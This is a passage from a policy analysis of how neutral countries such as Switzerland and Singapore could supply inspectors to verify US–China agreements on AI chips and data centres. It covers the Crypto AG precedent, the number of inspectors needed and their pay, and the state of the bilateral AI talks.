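A foreign state can secretly control a company in a neutral country, which is a risk even though neutral countries seem well suited to examining cameras, seals and network monitors. The best-known warning is the case of Crypto AG, a company based near Zug in Switzerland that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. Many customers chose it partly because it was Swiss. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought the company and arranged for it to sell machines with weakened encryption, so that they could read the customers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story in February 2020.

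Most employees did not know who owned the company, so they could honestly deny the deception. But a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign intelligence agencies were behind the company, and had later benefited from the arrangement. China and the Soviet Union never bought the machines. This history gives Beijing good reason to distrust monitoring equipment backed only by a neutral government's assurance.

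The Crypto AG affair does not rule out neutral suppliers, because inspectors can check equipment more thoroughly than the company's customers did. The checks suggested earlier for cameras, random dismantling and paired devices, work wherever the equipment was built, so a neutral factory adds little. A neutral laboratory would be more useful, because it could examine equipment after a dispute, for example if China said a camera contained a hidden radio and the United States denied it. Engineers from both sides should watch the examination.

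A neutral country could also host tests before a treaty exists. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes two current projects. Amodo is building a pilot system for re-running AI jobs on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo makes money from such work, so its optimism deserves some caution, but the published failures will be useful regardless of who funds them.

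### Which countries might qualify?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) gives the most developed argument for middle powers as go-betweens. Modern AI models are so hard to understand that governments increasingly rely on audits, certificates and documented procedures. If the great powers cannot credibly verify each other's systems, a technically capable country that deals with both sides can gain influence by running those procedures. Tran examines South Korea, Singapore and India.

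This argument concerns standards and certification, and does not easily extend to inspecting military data centres. A company may accept Singapore's test for a hiring algorithm even if its government would never let Singaporeans into a defence ministry's data centre. Tran also shows how middle powers benefit from ambiguity. South Korea, for example, keeps its options open with both sides by delaying firm commitments. That may be sensible foreign policy, but inspectors have to say clearly, and within weeks, whether chips are missing.

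| Candidate | Acceptance in Washington | Acceptance in Beijing | Expertise | Dependence and commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Good, with recent trade disputes | Fairly good | Strong computing and chemical-weapons laboratories | Nvidia chips; wants to host foreign data |
| Singapore | Good, with concern about smuggling | Fairly good | AI testing and data centres | American cloud companies and chips; large data-centre industry |
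| South Korea | Very good, as an ally | Doubtful | Chip manufacturing | Sells memory for AI chips, and sells heavily to China |
| India | Good | Poor | Many software engineers | Wants imported chips for its own AI industry |
| Norway | Very good, as an ally | Doubtful | Warhead verification exercises | Imported chips; smaller AI industry |

The ratings are rough judgements, since neither Washington nor Beijing has published a list of acceptable inspectors.

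Switzerland is probably the best overall candidate. Its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 Nvidia processors, so its engineers know how to run a large cluster. It has had a free-trade agreement with China since 2014. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* reports that Switzerland promotes its neutrality and privacy laws to governments that want to store data abroad. This gives it a commercial reason to protect its reputation for neutrality, but also a reason to avoid offending a large customer.

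The United States has several ways to put pressure on Switzerland. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed a limit on Swiss imports of AI chips, which the Trump administration cancelled that May. In August 2025 Trump imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, and in November he agreed to lower it to 15%. A Swiss inspector with evidence against an American company might worry about provoking another tariff, and Beijing would be aware of that risk.

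Singapore has more recent experience in testing AI. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes a programme to accredit outside testers, but these tests examine software rather than chip inventories. Singapore also hosted the 2018 summit between Trump and North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. However, the November 2026 American export rule lists Singapore as a diversion risk, and Singapore's police are investigating suspicious server shipments. The investigations could give it useful experience, but it would have a conflict of interest if missing chips had passed through its own companies.

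Singapore's links to American supply-chain policy may matter more to Beijing. It attended the first summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Business Today reports that a new declaration commits the group's signatories to stronger safeguards against the theft or illegal transfer of sensitive AI technology. Any country that signs would be helping the United States restrict China's access to chips while claiming to be neutral between the two.

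The other candidates have clearer political problems. India and China fought a deadly border clash in 2020. China froze political relations with Norway for six years after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. South Korea could supply valuable records of memory shipments, but its inspectors would sometimes be checking their own country's customers.

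Using inspectors from several neutral states would reduce the risk that a government hides a finding because it has been threatened. For example, three states could each send their own report to both rivals at the same time, without first agreeing on a common text. If pressure silenced one team, the rivals would still receive the other two reports. Majority voting would be simpler, but a rival could then suppress a finding by influencing only two of the three states.

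### How many inspectors, and at what pay?

The number of inspectors depends mainly on how often they visit:

inspectors needed = sites × visits per site × team size × working days per visit ÷ working days per year

Making 11 surprise visits a year to each of 100 declared sites, the rate suggested earlier for catching replicas, would require 550 inspectors, compared with the estimate of about 840 for permanent inspectors. This assumes that each visit takes a team of ten five working days at the site and five on travel and reports, and that each inspector works 200 days a year.

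At Shavit's rate, such a team could fully check about 215 chips in five days. If 1% of the chips were replicas, scattered individually among the racks, the team would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. A trial with ten sites and two visits a year would need ten inspectors, which one small country could probably supply.

Salaries are a bigger problem for inspection jobs that require experience in training frontier models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Experience in training frontier models matters for examining job logs, checking re-runs and recognising new ways to hide training, but inspectors don't need it to read chip labels or review camera images.

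If 500 of the inspectors earned $130,000 each and 50 specialists earned $500,000 each, salaries would total $90 million a year. If the specialists earned $3 million each, the total would be $215 million. Travel, translation, laboratories and management might double either figure. Even so, the chips at 100 sites with 100,000 each would be worth about $500 billion, so cost alone should not decide the issue.

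Governments have not budgeted on this scale for AI oversight. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that the main American agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, while the British institute has nearly $90 million. Neutral governments might also find it politically difficult to pay specialists several times more than their other officials. They could borrow engineers from universities for a year or two, or have the treaty's members pay the difference.

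The OPCW limits employment to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that it already loses experienced people as a result. With the same limit, a 550-person inspectorate would lose at least 79 people in an average year. AI companies might hire former inspectors for what they know about rivals' methods, so inspectors should agree to a paid waiting period before taking such jobs.

### Where the American–Chinese talks stand

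Washington and Beijing have begun discussing AI risks, but they have not publicly agreed on any limit for inspectors to check. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that a round of talks in Geneva in 2024 made no meaningful progress. China announced a new dialogue after a summit in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Washington at first issued no matching statement.

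China and the US started a dialogue on AI in September as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed later that month to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help prevent misunderstandings, but it relies on each government to report honestly. Delo adds that leading companies in both countries do not provide the information their governments would need.

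On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week, and Bessent later said they had agreed that humans should remain involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

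Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reported, in Romanian translation, Trump's statement that he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards but "didn't get into definitions". VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would probably include an international inspectorate. He might more readily accept direct inspections between the two countries, perhaps with a neutral laboratory to settle disputes.

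The two governments scheduled the next dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how to turn broad promises into checkable claims and how the two countries could develop verification tools together. They expect any practical arrangement to need more research, testing, and discussions with officials and companies.

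Two governments could test verification methods together before either accepts a limit. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods for verifying a treaty. For AI, a neutral country could provide a few racks of ordinary chips and let engineers from both sides try to cheat the checks. Both governments would see which checks failed without exposing a working data centre.
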